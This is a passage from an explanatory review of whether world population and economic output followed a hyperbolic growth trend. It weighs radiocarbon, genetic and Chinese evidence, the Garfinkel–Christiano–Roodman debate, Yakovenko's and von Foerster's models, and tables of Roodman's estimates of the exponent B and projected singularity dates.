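The main assumption, that more people leave more datable material, is doubtful when people change how they live. Farmers in permanent villages may leave more charcoal and bone per person than foragers do, or archaeologists may find theirs more easily. Christiano distrusts the method because a change in way of life is when researchers most want to know whether growth changed. He also notes that the supposed start of intensive farming is not a fixed event. Farming of some kind usually came earlier, and archaeologists may have picked the date because population began to rise then. Garfinkel granted that this was possible. He put the probability at about one in three that the radiocarbon data are almost no help in deciding which view of growth is right.

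Sampling can also distort the totals. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions* (2025), a study of the Central Andes, acknowledges that criticism of the approach is almost as widespread as its use. The study groups dates from the same site that lie within 200 years of each other, so that a few heavily dated sites do not dominate. This grouping may undercount large and urban settlements. If a growing share of people lived in towns, it would hide some of the later growth and of any acceleration.

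The beginning of a series is the least certain part. *Why it is easier to date Quaternary extinctions than human colonizations* (2026) simulates people arriving in a new region and archaeologists dating 30 of their sites. The oldest dated site is typically 486 years younger than the arrival, because the first settlers were few and much of what they left has disappeared. Calibration also adds errors. Zahid and colleagues found that the calibration curve had probably created several of the sharp spikes in their series, although many of the other swings were real.

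### Genes and Chinese records

Geneticists estimate past population sizes from the differences between living people's DNA. Two people's lines of descent have accumulated separate mutations since their last common ancestor, so the number of differences shows roughly how long ago that ancestor lived. In a small population, any two people are likely to share a recent ancestor. Geneticists can therefore estimate the size of the breeding population in each period from how many lines of descent merge in it.

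The result is the "effective" population size, the size of an idealised population with the same genetic diversity, and it can move in the opposite direction from the number of people. If a farming tribe wipes out a distant tribe and fills its land with a larger population, the number of people rises, but the lost diversity makes the effective size fall. A commenter on Garfinkel's review gave this example and added that ancient DNA shows many such replacements. Garfinkel had hoped that growth in effective size would be a rough proxy for growth in total population, but he agreed that it probably was not. Zahid and colleagues note that genetic studies have produced contradictory results on whether farming sped up growth.

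China has official population counts going back two thousand years, so it offers the best chance of a long series that does not depend on world tables. But there are more than a hundred counts, and they fluctuate sharply. Durand left out about 70% of them to get a smoother curve, and McEvedy and Jones smoothed the series further. This smoothing can make a history of surges and collapses look like gradual growth.

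McEvedy and Jones estimate that China's population doubled between 1000 and 1200, under the Song dynasty, growing about 0.35% a year. Europe's population grew by roughly half between 1500 and 1700, or 0.2% a year. Because China had grown faster centuries earlier, Europe's fast growth just before industrialisation is not good evidence that growth had been building up to it.

Christiano thought the Chinese series was the only one in the review that could be evidence on its own. He considered it compatible with gradual acceleration once the swings are averaged out. He also predicted, without citing a test, that Roodman's model would fit it better than a few exponentials spliced together.

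### The replies

In the discussion of the review, Christiano accepted the main point about the data. He thought the figure for 1 CE could plausibly be wrong by a factor of two, and agreed that such an error would make it impossible to infer anything about growth between then and 1500. But he denied that this favours a sudden break. If the early data are uninformative, he argued, people should return to their earlier views and then take into account the clear acceleration after 1500, where the figures are better.

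How much the early data matter depends on whether one measures history in doublings of output or in years. In Roodman's series, output doubled 7.4 times in the 11,500 years before 1500 and 8.1 times in the 519 years after. Christiano expects the wait for the next acceleration to be a small multiple of the current doubling time, so he counts in doublings, which makes the period since 1500 about half of the record. Someone who thinks accelerations are equally likely in any century would count in years, and the same period would then be less than a twentieth of the record.

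Garfinkel answered that the data after 1500 cannot separate the two views, because growth also rises during a one-off transition. He said that which data to use depends on the reason for fitting the equation. The earlier data are nearly all that matters for testing Kremer's explanation of the Industrial Revolution, since growth rises afterwards under every theory. But there is no reason to discard the later data when extrapolating into the future. This seems to explain much of the disagreement, since Garfinkel was mainly testing an explanation and Christiano was mainly making a forecast.

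Roodman objected that the review mostly tests whether B = 1. Since any positive B leads to a singularity, rejecting B = 1 doesn't answer the question in the review's title. Garfinkel called this "a completely valid criticism". He had begun by testing B = 1 and had only partly rewritten the review around B > 0. He had kept B = 1 for the radiocarbon graphs because one can tell an exponential from a strictly hyperbolic curve by eye, but can hardly tell it from a curve between the two.

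Roodman also objected that the hypothesis had no stated error term, so no data could count decisively against it. Garfinkel replied that an exponent significantly below 0.5 would count against it, given accurate population data from 5000 BCE to 1700 and a realistic model of the shocks. Nobody has data good enough to run that test. Separate histories for regions that had little contact before 1500 would help, but Roodman found them too sparse. McEvedy and Jones give only seven dates for the Americas up to and including 1500, and Eurasia makes up so much of the world total that fitting it separately changes little.

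Invention could also have been speeding up for centuries before world output did. Anton Howes, an economic historian who joined the discussion, pointed out that an invention's effect on total output depends on the size of the industry that uses it. A great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed the total, because most of the economy was farming.

### One slow step

If growth was not accelerating before 1500, its rise afterwards needs an explanation. Garfinkel leans towards a single "phase transition" lasting a few centuries, in which some barrier to growth disappeared or a new feedback began. He thinks earlier growth was more likely irregular, with a rough limit on its rate, than exponential.

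Garfinkel's reasons come mostly from economic history. Before industrialisation, people got nearly all their energy from plants, which they burned or fed to animals and workers. This made it very hard to raise energy use per person until fossil fuels removed the limit. The sources of growth changed too. He attributes much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 to new crops, newly cleared land and larger markets, and a small part to better machines.

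Geography is perhaps his best argument. If larger populations produce more ideas and so faster growth, China should have had a great advantage over Britain, since it had similar technology and about thirty times as many people. But Britain industrialised first, and historians generally think China made little technical progress in the same period. Modern growth rates also differ enormously for reasons other than population. South Korea's economy may have grown about ten times as fast as North Korea's for much of its history, and institutions explain most of that difference. Similar institutional obstacles could once have held back every country.

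The historian Robert Allen's account shows how such a step might have happened. Expanding trade raised wages in England, which made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and cheap coal made them worth running. Work in trade and manufacturing had also spread literacy and numeracy. Technology then began to sustain the growth that trade had started, and other countries copied the technology.

Christiano does not find the British lead surprising. In models like Roodman's, random shocks can move industrialisation by about 500 years, so they could easily produce a gap of a few centuries between Britain and China. He thinks China would probably have industrialised not long after Europe. Garfinkel replied that almost all economic historians disagree. He cited estimates that Chinese income per person fell by about a quarter between 1600 and 1840, though he did not know how large their errors were.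 The fast population growth of that period came largely from new crops from the Americas, which grew on land too poor for rice or wheat.

Roodman defends the single trend by arguing that economists use "technology" to mean anything that raises output from given inputs, including institutions and culture. A larger population also experiments more with these. This broad definition makes Kremer's theory more plausible as an account of history but harder to test, since almost any cause of growth then counts as technology.

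If there was only one step, a positive B for the whole record mainly reflects the size of that step, and there is no trend to extend. Garfinkel suspects that this is common. When a growth rate has recently risen, a hyperbola is often the simplest curve that fits, but he expects that the rise is more often a one-off change than part of a hyperbolic trend. He considers the single step at least about as plausible as a noisy hyperbolic trend, but does not claim that the data favour it. Christiano said that his forecast would barely change even if he lost every point in the argument, because he had only ever taken "maybe, maybe not" from the historical curve.

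## The case that the trend ended in the twentieth century

Censuses and national accounts for the decades since 1960 show that growth rates have stopped rising. This evidence is more direct than the evidence on growth before 1500, which is disputed because it relies on guesses about people who left no censuses. Some researchers conclude that population and output did follow a hyperbola for a time but departed from it when the conditions behind it changed, so it is a mistake to extrapolate the earlier acceleration.

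### A hyperbola that began in 1700

The physicist Victor Yakovenko has worked out this view in the most detail, though for population rather than output. His 2025 paper, *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, divides the years from 10,000 BCE to 2023 into four stages. In the first, which lasted until about 3000 BCE, population grew exponentially with a time constant of 2,800 years (the time it takes to multiply by about 2.7), so it doubled roughly every 1,940 years. The abstract gives the time constant as 2,080 years, but only 2,800 is consistent with the paper's other figures.

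After 3000 BCE population rose above that exponential path. Yakovenko covers both stages with one equation,

growth rate = 1/T + N/C

where N is population and T and C are constants. While N is small, the first term dominates and growth is nearly exponential. As N gets larger, the second term takes over and growth becomes strictly hyperbolic. In the fitted curve the two terms are equal at 390 million people, a level it reaches in 1191. The exponent B therefore has no single value in this equation. It starts near 0, passes 0.5 at 390 million people and approaches 1. That would explain why Garfinkel, using data that stopped at 1700, found an exponent well below 1, though both results depend on the same kind of guesswork about ancient populations.

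This slow curve would not reach infinity until 3130, and it would put today's population at about 800 million. Around 1693 a second curve of the same form replaces it, with a time constant of 593 years. The population is then 580 million, and the two sets of constants imply that its growth rate jumps from 0.09% to 0.39% a year. The account therefore has a break at the start of the industrial era, much like the single step that Garfinkel favours, followed by about three centuries of nearly hyperbolic growth that would reach infinity in 2030 if it continued. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* similarly puts the length of the hyperbolic period at about 290 years.

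Yakovenko attributes the break to fossil fuels. From 1700 to 2000, carbon dioxide in the air rose almost linearly with population, by 17.7 parts per million for each additional billion people. He takes this as a sign that fuel supported more people, who in turn extracted more fuel. The relation is suggestive, but any two series that rise slowly for two centuries and quickly in the third will look closely related.

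### How the population hyperbola ended

If growth is strictly hyperbolic, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity. In Yakovenko's graph the points bend above the line after 2000. He describes the bend with a formula from physics that keeps 1/N from ever reaching zero:

1/N² = 1/H² + 1/M²

H is the population on the hyperbola and M is a maximum. The last term has little effect while H is small, and N approaches M as H goes to infinity. In the best fit, population peaks at 8.23 billion in 2030, then falls to 5.82 billion by 2062. The fall follows from the formula, which makes the decline a mirror image of the rise. Yakovenko did not derive it from data on births. In an earlier formula by Sergei Kapitza, population levels off permanently. Yakovenko rejects that formula because it requires the yearly increase in population to peak at the singularity date, but the actual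 increase peaked decades before 2030.

Recent data already cast some doubt on the forecast. The United Nations figures in Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) put the population at 8.301 billion on 1 July 2026, above the predicted maximum. That excess is not decisive on its own, because Yakovenko fitted World Bank figures, which run slightly lower, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives only 8.2 billion for the same month. The growth rate is stronger evidence against the forecast. His curve should be growing by about 0.3% a year by now, but the United Nations figure is 0.83%. He allows that the peak may come a decade or two late, which he regards as a tiny delay on the scale of human history.

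The fit also puts the slowdown too late. On the fitted curve, growth peaks in the late 1990s at about 1.6% a year. Actual growth was above 2% in the 1960s and had dropped to about 1.2% by the early 2000s, according to DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025). Yakovenko explains the slowdown by saying that growth could not keep accelerating once its time scale, the reciprocal of the growth rate, had shrunk to a human lifetime. His fitted minimum is 64 years, but the actual time scale was already under 50 years in the 1960s, which undercuts this explanation.

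Growth rates suggest an earlier date for the end. In 1980, the hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030 required population growth of about 2.1% a year, but the actual rate was 1.8%. *Models of the World human population growth* (2009) shows that the growth rate rose linearly with population until there were about 3 billion people, around 1960, and then fell. The growth rate of surplus product (output per person beyond subsistence) peaked at the same population, at 4% a year.

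### The date named in 1960

Von Foerster's formula has population reaching infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. There were about 8.33 billion people on that day, if the United Nations figure for July is carried forward at 0.83% a year. The formula already gave more than 25 billion for 2020, as IBTimes UK's *End of the World Today?* (2026) notes. The published error range of 5.5 years extends into 2032, but a curve that reached infinity then would still put today's population at some 30 billion.

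Population nevertheless kept up with the formula until the early 1990s, although its growth rate peaked much earlier, at about 2.3% in 1963 according to IBTimes UK, or at 2.1% in 1970 in the figures that Johansen and Sornette used. The delay arose because population is the sum of all past growth. In 1963 the formula required growth of only about 1.6%, so population pulled ahead of it. Growth dropped below the required rate in the 1970s, but the formula's value did not catch up with the actual population until the 1990s. The two matched closely in the early 1990s because the formula's value was then overtaking the actual population, with the formula requiring growth of 3% a year and the world growing at about half that rate.

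The biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right" (*In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, 2026).

### Output since 1960

World output stopped following its earlier trend at about the same time. The doubling times in Christiano's list shortened until about 1975 and then lengthened. Output would double in 14 years at the average growth rate of the 1960s, compared with 23 years at the rate forecast for 2026.

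To see how large the departure is, one needs a curve fitted to data from before it. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) has one for world output from 1 CE to 1973, in billions of 1990 dollars:

output = 227,906 / (1987 − year)

A simple hyperbola that reaches infinity in 1987 requires a growth rate of 1 divided by the years left, which is 3.7% in 1960, 7.1% in 1973 and 14% in 1980. The paper's preferred curve is a quadratic hyperbola, in which output is inversely proportional to the square of the years left. This curve has a B of 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate. It arises if population and income per person each follow a simple hyperbola towards the same date, because output is their product.

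The table compares actual growth with two versions of continued acceleration. The third column shows the simple hyperbola above. The last column starts from the actual growth rate of the 1960s and raises it as output rises, using a B of 0.55 and actual world output.

| Period | Actual growth (% a year) | Required by the simple hyperbola | Required if growth had kept rising from its 1960s rate |
|---|---|---|---|
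| 1950–1960 | 4.7 | 3.2 | – |
| 1960–1970 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 |
| 1970–1980 | 3.8 | 9.3 | 6.3 |
| 1980–1990 | 3.1 | infinite in 1987 | 7.6 |
| 1990–2000 | 3.1 | – | 9.0 |
| 2000–2010 | 3.9 | – | 10.9 |
| 2010–2019 | 3.6 | – | 13.2 |
| 2025 | 3.5 | – | over 14 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 3.1 | – | over 14 |

The figures up to 2019 are from Roodman's series. Those for 2025 and 2026 are from the International Monetary Fund's October 2026 outlook, as Khaleej Times reported in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The Fund expects growth of 3.4% in 2027. It credits investment in artificial intelligence with offsetting much of the damage from war and expensive oil in 2026. Growth is still below the 2000 to 2019 average of 3.7% given in NCB Capital Markets' *IMF Cuts the Outlook for Global Growth* (2026). The United Nations' *World Economic Situation and Prospects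 as of mid-2026* (2026) forecasts less growth, 2.5% in 2026 and 2.8% in 2027. The two bodies weight countries differently, but neither set of figures shows acceleration.

The last column makes the trend look worse than it should, because the 1960s were an exceptionally fast decade. Roodman's own fit, in which that decade's speed counts as good luck, implied growth of 6.4% in the 2010s, still well above the actual rate. Assuming that growth responds much less to the size of output does not fit the data either. By 2019 output was almost seven times its 1965 level, so even a B of 0.25 would have raised growth from 5% to about 8%.

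Between the 1960s and the first two decades of this century, output growth fell by about 1.3 percentage points and population growth by about 0.8. Slower population growth thus accounts directly for roughly 60% of the fall in output growth, not counting any effect that fewer people might have on invention. The rest comes from slower growth in income per person.

### What plots of reciprocals can hide

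Nielsen (2016), in *The unresolved mystery of the great divergence is solved*, claims that output, population and income per person followed hyperbolic paths until recently and then moved to slower ones, with no takeoff at the Industrial Revolution. In his fits to Maddison's regional figures, income per person left its hyperbolic path around 1870 in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union and around 1913 in Western Europe and Latin America. In Asia and Africa, it was still on that path when the data ended. If he is right, the trend ended at different times in different regions, mostly well before 1960.

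Nielsen identifies hyperbolas by plotting reciprocals, as Yakovenko does, and looking for a straight line. This is a good way to find a possible singularity date, but a poor way to judge how well a hyperbola describes the modern economy. If 1/output is plotted from Roodman's figures for world output on a chart 20 centimetres tall, with the year 1 CE at the top, the point for 1950 is 3 millimetres from the bottom and the point for 2000 is less than half a millimetre from it. The sevenfold rise in output between those years therefore takes up less than 3 millimetres of the chart. The figure for 1 CE, one of the least reliable, has a large influence on the fit. If true output that year was 20% lower, its point moves up by 5 centimetres.

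A straight line also only indicates a B of 1, so someone looking for one would miss a trend with a B of 0.55.

Fits to output itself have the opposite fault, since the last few large values dominate them. The simple hyperbola fitted to the years 1 to 1973 explains 99.6% of the variation in world output, yet within a few years of 1973 it required growth rates that no decade has come near. The graph of doubling times in the Slate Star Codex post *1960* has a related problem. Its horizontal axis shows the number of years before 2020 on a logarithmic scale, so the 15 years from 2000 to 2015 take up as much width as the 180 years from 1780 to 1960. If the axis counted back from 2100 instead, the recent period would be a fifth as wide as the earlier one, and the bend after 1960 would look much less dramatic. Comparing actual growth rates with those a curve requires, as in the table above, does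 not depend on such choices.

### The demographic transition

Most people who think the trend has ended say it ended because parents began to have fewer children as societies grew richer, so more output no longer brought more people.

Scott Alexander's *1960* gives the popular version of this argument. For most of history, better harvests fed more people, who had more ideas, some of which improved later harvests. In the twentieth century, families chose to have fewer children than they could feed, and the gains went into machines and higher incomes. Machines such as tractors replaced workers but did not invent anything, so the number of potential inventors stopped growing ever faster. Alexander therefore expects growth rates to stay about level. He dates the change to 1960, but acknowledges that most inventions come from a few rich countries where population growth slowed earlier.

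Davidson's explanation uses that earlier date. In the models he draws on, people, capital and technology combine to make output. Until the late nineteenth century, more output led to more of all three. Together they have increasing returns, meaning that doubling all three more than doubles output, so growth accelerated. Around 1880, in the leading economies, rising output stopped producing more people. It still led to more capital and technology, but those two alone do not have increasing returns, so growth stopped accelerating.

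This explains why output per person in the leading economies then grew so steadily, by about 2% a year, which Alexander's version leaves open. Davidson argues that the number of researchers kept growing exponentially, but each further 1% improvement in technology took more research than the one before, and the two effects balanced. Because this balance depends on growing research effort, he expects slower population growth to reduce growth in output per person as well, and he considers stagnation highly plausible.

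World growth peaked some eighty years after 1880, and growth in poorer countries can explain the delay. World output growth includes population growth and the progress of economies that are catching up, and both were increasing long after the feedback had stopped in the leading countries. World population growth rose from about 0.8% a year in 1900 to more than 2% in the 1960s. But if this explains the delay, some of the twentieth century's acceleration was a delayed spread of existing technology and medicine, and should not count as evidence that a larger world economy generates faster growth.

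The demographer Dean Spears takes that thought further, telling Popular Science that von Foerster had misunderstood where population growth comes from. Population grew because better nutrition, sanitation and medicine kept more children alive, not because women were having many more of them. That can happen only once, because death rates cannot fall below zero and families tend to have fewer children when most of them survive. If Spears is right, the surge in population would have ended regardless of what happened to invention. His account is at least as consistent with a single step as with a hyperbolic trend that broke down.

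The average number of children per woman has fallen from four in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, according to Frank Swiaczny of Germany's Federal Institute for Population Research, quoted in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*. Population is still growing mainly because the large generations born earlier are now of childbearing age.

### An ending or a pause

Sixty years is half a per cent of the time since 10,000 BCE. Growth has also stalled before. In Roodman's series, output grew by about 0.13% a year in the last millennium BCE and only a third as fast in the first millennium CE, before it sped up again. Someone who extrapolated from the year 900 might have concluded that the trend had ended. Davidson argues more cautiously that growth rates have risen greatly over history for reasons nobody fully understands, so even 120 years of steady growth in the leading economies cannot rule out another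 rise.

The comparison with the first millennium is weaker than it looks, partly because the figure for 1 CE is so doubtful. Output also rose by only about half during that stall, whereas it has risen about sevenfold, or nearly three doublings, since 1965. If we measure history in doublings of output, as Christiano prefers, the present stall covers almost a fifth of the record, which counts against his argument that the next acceleration may be close.

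The demographic explanation also implies that this stall is fundamentally different from the earlier one. After the first millennium, more food still meant more people, so the feedback could resume. Greater output no longer has that effect, so anyone who expects acceleration to return needs something to replace population growth in the feedback. Whether machines could do so is a question about growth models, not the historical record.

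If the trend has ended, growth should drift downwards. In the United Nations projections in Statistics Times, population growth falls to 0.5% a year by 2046 and turns negative by 2084. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future*, a 2017 paper, describes world output as now growing roughly exponentially and projects that it will be about 12 times as large in 2100 as in 2000, an average growth rate of 2.5% a year. If Davidson's account of research is right, even that rate could be too high once there are fewer new researchers.

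If the trend has only paused, doubling times will shrink again, though nobody who holds this view can say when. The fastest decade so far is the 1960s, so ten years of growth above 5% would be strong evidence for a pause. Under both views, growth should stay around 3%, its current rate, for the next few years. Each further decade at that rate would make the pause longer and the single trend harder to defend, but the forecast of a new acceleration can't be conclusively disproved because it has no date.

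## How far the estimate moves with the data, the period and the method

Extending the historical acceleration into the future requires a value of B and a current growth rate, and both depend on the data used in the fit. The table below compares the main estimates. Every row down to French incomes comes from Roodman, who used the same equation and method throughout and no data after 2019. "Annual" means that he used every year from 1950 on, and "decennial" means that he used one figure per decade plus 2019. By the median year, half of the futures that the fitted equation allows have reached infinity.

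| Data | B | Standard error of B | F | Median year of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWP since 1 million BCE, annual | 0.518 | 0.028 | 3.8 | 2060 |
| GWP since 1 million BCE, decennial | 0.630 | 0.041 | 3.0 | 2041 |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, annual | 0.429 | 0.042 | 5.0 | 2073 |
| GWP since 10,000 BCE, decennial (preferred) | 0.552 | 0.049 | 3.5 | 2047 |
| Preferred sample, old figures scaled down | 0.492 | not given | 4.1 | 2050 |
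| Preferred sample, old figures scaled up | 0.616 | not given | 3.1 | 2043 |
| Preferred sample, ending in 2000 | 0.595 | not given | 3.2 | 2031 |
| De Long's output series, ending in 2000 | 0.517 | not given | 3.8 | 2022 |
| Population since 10,000 BCE | 0.558 | 0.068 | 3.5 | 2175 |
| World income per person since 10,000 BCE | 1.699 | 0.335 | 1.5 | 2028 |
| French income per person since 10,000 BCE | 0.945 | 0.262 | 2.1 | 2065 |
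| Kremer, population since 1 million BCE, to the 1980s | 1.03 | 0.081 | 2.0 | none |
| Kremer, population since 1 million BCE, to the 1960s | 1.22 | 0.112 | 1.8 | none |
| AI Impacts, De Long's series without new goods | 0.5 to 0.75 | none | 2.5 to 4 | none |

The first four rows use the same output series, yet F ranges from 3 to 5. The standard errors do not account for this difference. For GWP since 10,000 BCE with annual data, the 95% range for B ends at 0.51. For GWP since 1 million BCE with decennial data, it begins at 0.55. The ranges do not overlap, even though the two samples share every decennial figure since 10,000 BCE. A standard error measures how much the estimate would vary between histories if the equation were right. It does not include the effect of the choice of sample.

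### Annual data and the oldest data

Using annual figures lowers the estimate of B by 0.11 or 0.12. If Roodman's equation were exactly right, they would make the estimate more precise without biasing it. Roodman expected the drop, because output that is above its trend in a boom then grows slowly for a while, and output that is below it in a slump then grows quickly. A positive B implies the opposite, that growth is faster when output is higher. These swings mostly cancel out over a decade, but annual data include them. The annual figures all come from the modern period, when output is highest, so they flatten the top end of the relation between output and growth, which lowers the estimate.

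Another possible reason counts against the preferred fit. In Roodman's equation, B also affects the size of the random shocks. At the preferred estimates, these are so large by 2019 (about 10% of output in a typical year) that a run of negative shocks could explain the slow growth since 1960. Annual figures show that output is steadier than this, and fitting the equation to them reduces the typical shock to a little under 5%. Smaller shocks can explain less of the slow growth, so the growth that the equation implies for recent decades also has to fall. If this is what happens, the annual data make the estimate more accurate rather than distorting it.

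The annual fits fail a test of whether observations are spread evenly across their predicted distributions. The decennial fits pass it, perhaps only because they have fewer observations. The sample with the smallest standard error in the table, GWP since 1 million BCE with annual data, is among those that fail.

Deevey's three figures for dates before 10,000 BCE instead raise B by 0.08 or 0.09. In Roodman's series, output rose 32-fold in the 990,000 years before 10,000 BCE, or by about 0.00035% a year. In the following 10,000 years it rose 49-fold, which is about a hundred times as fast. From the middle of the first period to the middle of the second, the growth rate doubled almost seven times while output doubled only about five times, which alone would give a B above 1.

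AI Impacts notes that its overall conclusions do not seem sensitive to the population figures from before 10,000 BCE. In Roodman's fits, the sign of B also seems insensitive to these figures, but its size is more sensitive.

The oldest figures also make the fitted equation a poor description of history. With annual data after 1950, the equation implies a 98% chance that the economy of 1 million BCE would never take off. Roodman ran 99 simulated histories from that starting point, and only one escaped decline. He suggests that humanity may have been extremely lucky, or that the model may be substantially incomplete, "which surely it is".

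Davidson considers the objection that an equation that fails for foragers cannot be trusted for a future kind of economy. He gives it little weight, partly for Roodman's reason about language and partly because people could not accumulate much capital before they settled down. These are good reasons to start in 10,000 BCE, but they also imply that the equation can stop applying when conditions change, and critics say this happened in the twentieth century.

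### Errors in the old output figures

Roodman tested how much errors in the ancient figures could change his result by shifting them all at once. He expressed the HYDE error range for each date as a fraction h, which is 1 for 10,000 BCE and 0.01 for recent years. He multiplied every output figure by e^(−h) in one run and by e^h in another. Output in 10,000 BCE falls from $1.6 billion to $0.6 billion in the first run and rises to $4.3 billion in the second, while output in 2019 changes by 1%.

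Lower figures for ancient output reduce B to 0.492, because output then doubles more times between the ancient period and today for roughly the same rise in the growth rate. Higher figures raise B to 0.616. The median year moves by only three or four years, because the modern figures hardly change and they largely determine how fast the fitted curve is growing today.

This test suggests that errors in the same direction at every date matter little. It does not cover figures that are too low at one date and too high at the next, which distort growth rates much more. For example, correcting a moderate error in the figure for 1 CE could remove the acceleration before 1500.

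Davidson writes that Roodman's changes to the data always moved the median date by less than five years. That is true of the scaling test, but switching to De Long's series moved the date by nine years, and the choice among the four GWP samples moves it by up to 32. Davidson's broader argument is more persuasive. Growth was certainly much slower in the distant past than it is now, so any fit of this equation to the whole record will predict further acceleration, even if the data in between are wrong. He adds that the true growth rate might still have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600, in which case the prediction would change little but the evidence for the theory behind it would be much weaker.

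### Why the date can come earlier while B falls

When Roodman replaced his own series with De Long's, the median year in which projected output becomes infinite moved from 2031 to 2022, even though B, which measures how strongly growth responds to the size of the economy, fell from 0.595 to 0.517. The time left is 1 divided by the product of B and the current growth rate, so a lower B alone would delay that year, but a higher current growth rate can outweigh this effect.

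Both of these fits end in 2000. With Roodman's series, the fitted curve reaches infinity 31 years later, so the formula implies that it was growing by 5.4% a year in 2000. With De Long's, it reaches infinity after 22 years, which implies growth of 8.8% a year. The fall in B would have delayed infinity to about 2036 if the implied growth rate had stayed at 5.4%, but the higher growth rate more than offset that delay.

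De Long's allowance for new goods probably explains both changes. It adds about two doublings to the rise in output between 1800 and 2000. With the allowance, output grows by 1.5% a year from 1700 to 1950, compared with 1.0% in Roodman's series, so the fitted curve is rising faster by the present. The two extra doublings also spread the historical rise in the growth rate over a wider range of output, which lowers B.

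Roodman does not say which version of De Long's series he used, but a rough calculation suggests it was the one with the allowance. The calculation takes average growth rates before 1 CE and from 1950 to 2000, then divides the number of doublings in the growth rate by the number of doublings in output between the midpoints of the two periods. Switching from Roodman's series to De Long's with the allowance lowers this ratio by about 0.08, the same as the fall in Roodman's estimate. Switching to De Long's series without the allowance lowers it by only about 0.01.

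The same formula gives the growth rate that each fit implies for 2019. The last column of the next table uses the estimated B but starts from a growth rate of 3.7%, the actual average between 2000 and 2019.

| GWP sample | B | Growth implied for 2019 (% a year) | Year of infinity in the fit | Year of infinity from actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 1 million BCE, annual | 0.518 | 4.7 | 2060 | 2071 |
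| Since 1 million BCE, decennial | 0.630 | 7.2 | 2041 | 2062 |
| Since 10,000 BCE, annual | 0.429 | 4.3 | 2073 | 2082 |
| Since 10,000 BCE, decennial (preferred) | 0.552 | 6.5 | 2047 | 2068 |
| Preferred, old figures scaled down | 0.492 | 6.6 | 2050 | 2074 |
| Preferred, old figures scaled up | 0.616 | 6.8 | 2043 | 2063 |

These calculations assume smooth curves, without shocks or depreciation. Davidson puts the preferred model's median prediction for growth in 2019 at 7.1%. A smooth curve growing that fast in 2019 would reach infinity in about 2045, and the model's random shocks delay the median to 2047.

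Every fit implies faster growth than the world had, and the decennial fits imply nearly twice the actual rate. The annual fits are closer, which is a point in their favour. Starting from the actual rate delays every date by nine to 24 years. It also narrows the gap between the earliest and latest dates from 32 years to 20, so a good part of the spread comes from differences in how fast the fits imply the economy is growing now.

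The projected date of infinite output also moves later as new data arrive. Extending the end of Roodman's series from 2000 to 2019 moved it 16 years, from 2031 to 2047. An older fit, with B fixed at 1 and data up to 1973, gave 1987.

Adding data from the years since 2019 would probably delay the estimated date of infinite output again. On a smooth path from 2019 to infinity in 2047, output in 2026 would be about 68% above its 2019 level and growing by more than 8% a year. Seven years of growth at 3.7% would have raised it by only 29%. Starting from the 3.1% growth that the International Monetary Fund forecasts for 2026, a curve with a B of 0.552 reaches infinity in about 2084.

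### Population

Roodman's estimate of B for population is 0.558, almost the same as for output, so in these fits the two respond to their own size in nearly the same way. The median year for population is later, 2175, because population was growing more slowly. By the formula, a curve with this B and 156 years left is growing by about 1.15% a year in 2019, close to the actual population growth of about 1.1%. Output was growing nearly three times as fast as population that year, and its fitted curve was growing even faster.

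The similar values of B are not surprising, because population accounts for most of the growth in output until the last two centuries. Roodman attributes the late date to the worldwide fall in fertility, which the equation cannot predict. The date is also imprecise, with a standard error of 48 years. The population fit fails the test for unrelated surprises even more clearly than the preferred fit for output.

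Kremer also used population, and his estimate of 1.03 is almost twice as high. The two estimates differ in method and also in period, since Kremer's data go back to 1 million BCE. In Roodman's simulations, estimates from a regression like Kremer's had a standard deviation of 0.136, which puts 1.03 about 3.5 standard deviations above 0.558. The simulations were for output, but if they roughly apply to population too, the imprecision of Kremer's method alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The older data probably contribute, but they raised B by less than 0.1 in the fits for output. A wide range of exponents fits Kremer's data nearly as well, so the gap may be due more to how weakly the population data constrain the exponent than to either method.

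### Income per person

The estimates of B for income per person measure how its growth rate responds to its level, so they are not comparable with estimates of B for total output. They look like evidence of much stronger acceleration because, with a B of 1.70, income per person would have to rise by only half for its growth rate to double.

Since 10,000 BCE, output has doubled 15.5 times and income per person only 4.6 times. Suppose, as a simplification, that income rose by 0.3% for every 1% rise in output throughout. Income growth would then be proportional to output growth, and therefore to output^0.55. Since output^0.55 would be proportional to income^(0.55/0.3), the exponent for income would be about 1.8. The estimate of 1.70 is therefore roughly what one would expect from a B of 0.55 for output. It is high because income has doubled far fewer times than output.

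Income per person hardly rose before 1500 and then grew rapidly, a pattern the equation fits poorly. When Roodman started the fitted model from income in 10,000 BCE, income had reached infinity in half of the simulated histories by about 6800 BCE. The corresponding date for output is 1527. He also points out that the equation suits income per person poorly in theory, because a society can reinvest part of its total output, but income per person also depends on the number of people, which the equation leaves out. The median year of 2028 should carry little weight, since it implies income growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, compared with an actual average of 2.5% since 2000.

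Roodman used France to represent the most productive economies, so the French estimate concerns whether income in those economies has grown faster as it has risen. The answer is uncertain, because the standard error of B is 0.262 and the median year of 2065 has a standard error of 43 years. The French data are still evidence against exponential growth (p = 0.016), but weaker evidence than the data for output, population or world income. Davidson notes that French income was below the model's median prediction at every observation after 1870. The fit implies growth of about 2.3% in 2019, but French income per person had grown by only about 0.7% a year since 2000.

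### Starting the data later

One check on the unreliable ancient figures is to leave them out. Davidson refitted Roodman's equation to series starting in 10,000 BCE, 2000 BCE, 1 CE, 1000, 1300, 1600 and 1800. Every fit eventually led to growth above 30% a year. This was almost guaranteed, because growth was faster at the end of each series than at the beginning. But the later the data started, the later the median date for reaching that rate. The equation gave a better than even chance of 30% growth by 2100 only when the data started in 1300 or earlier.

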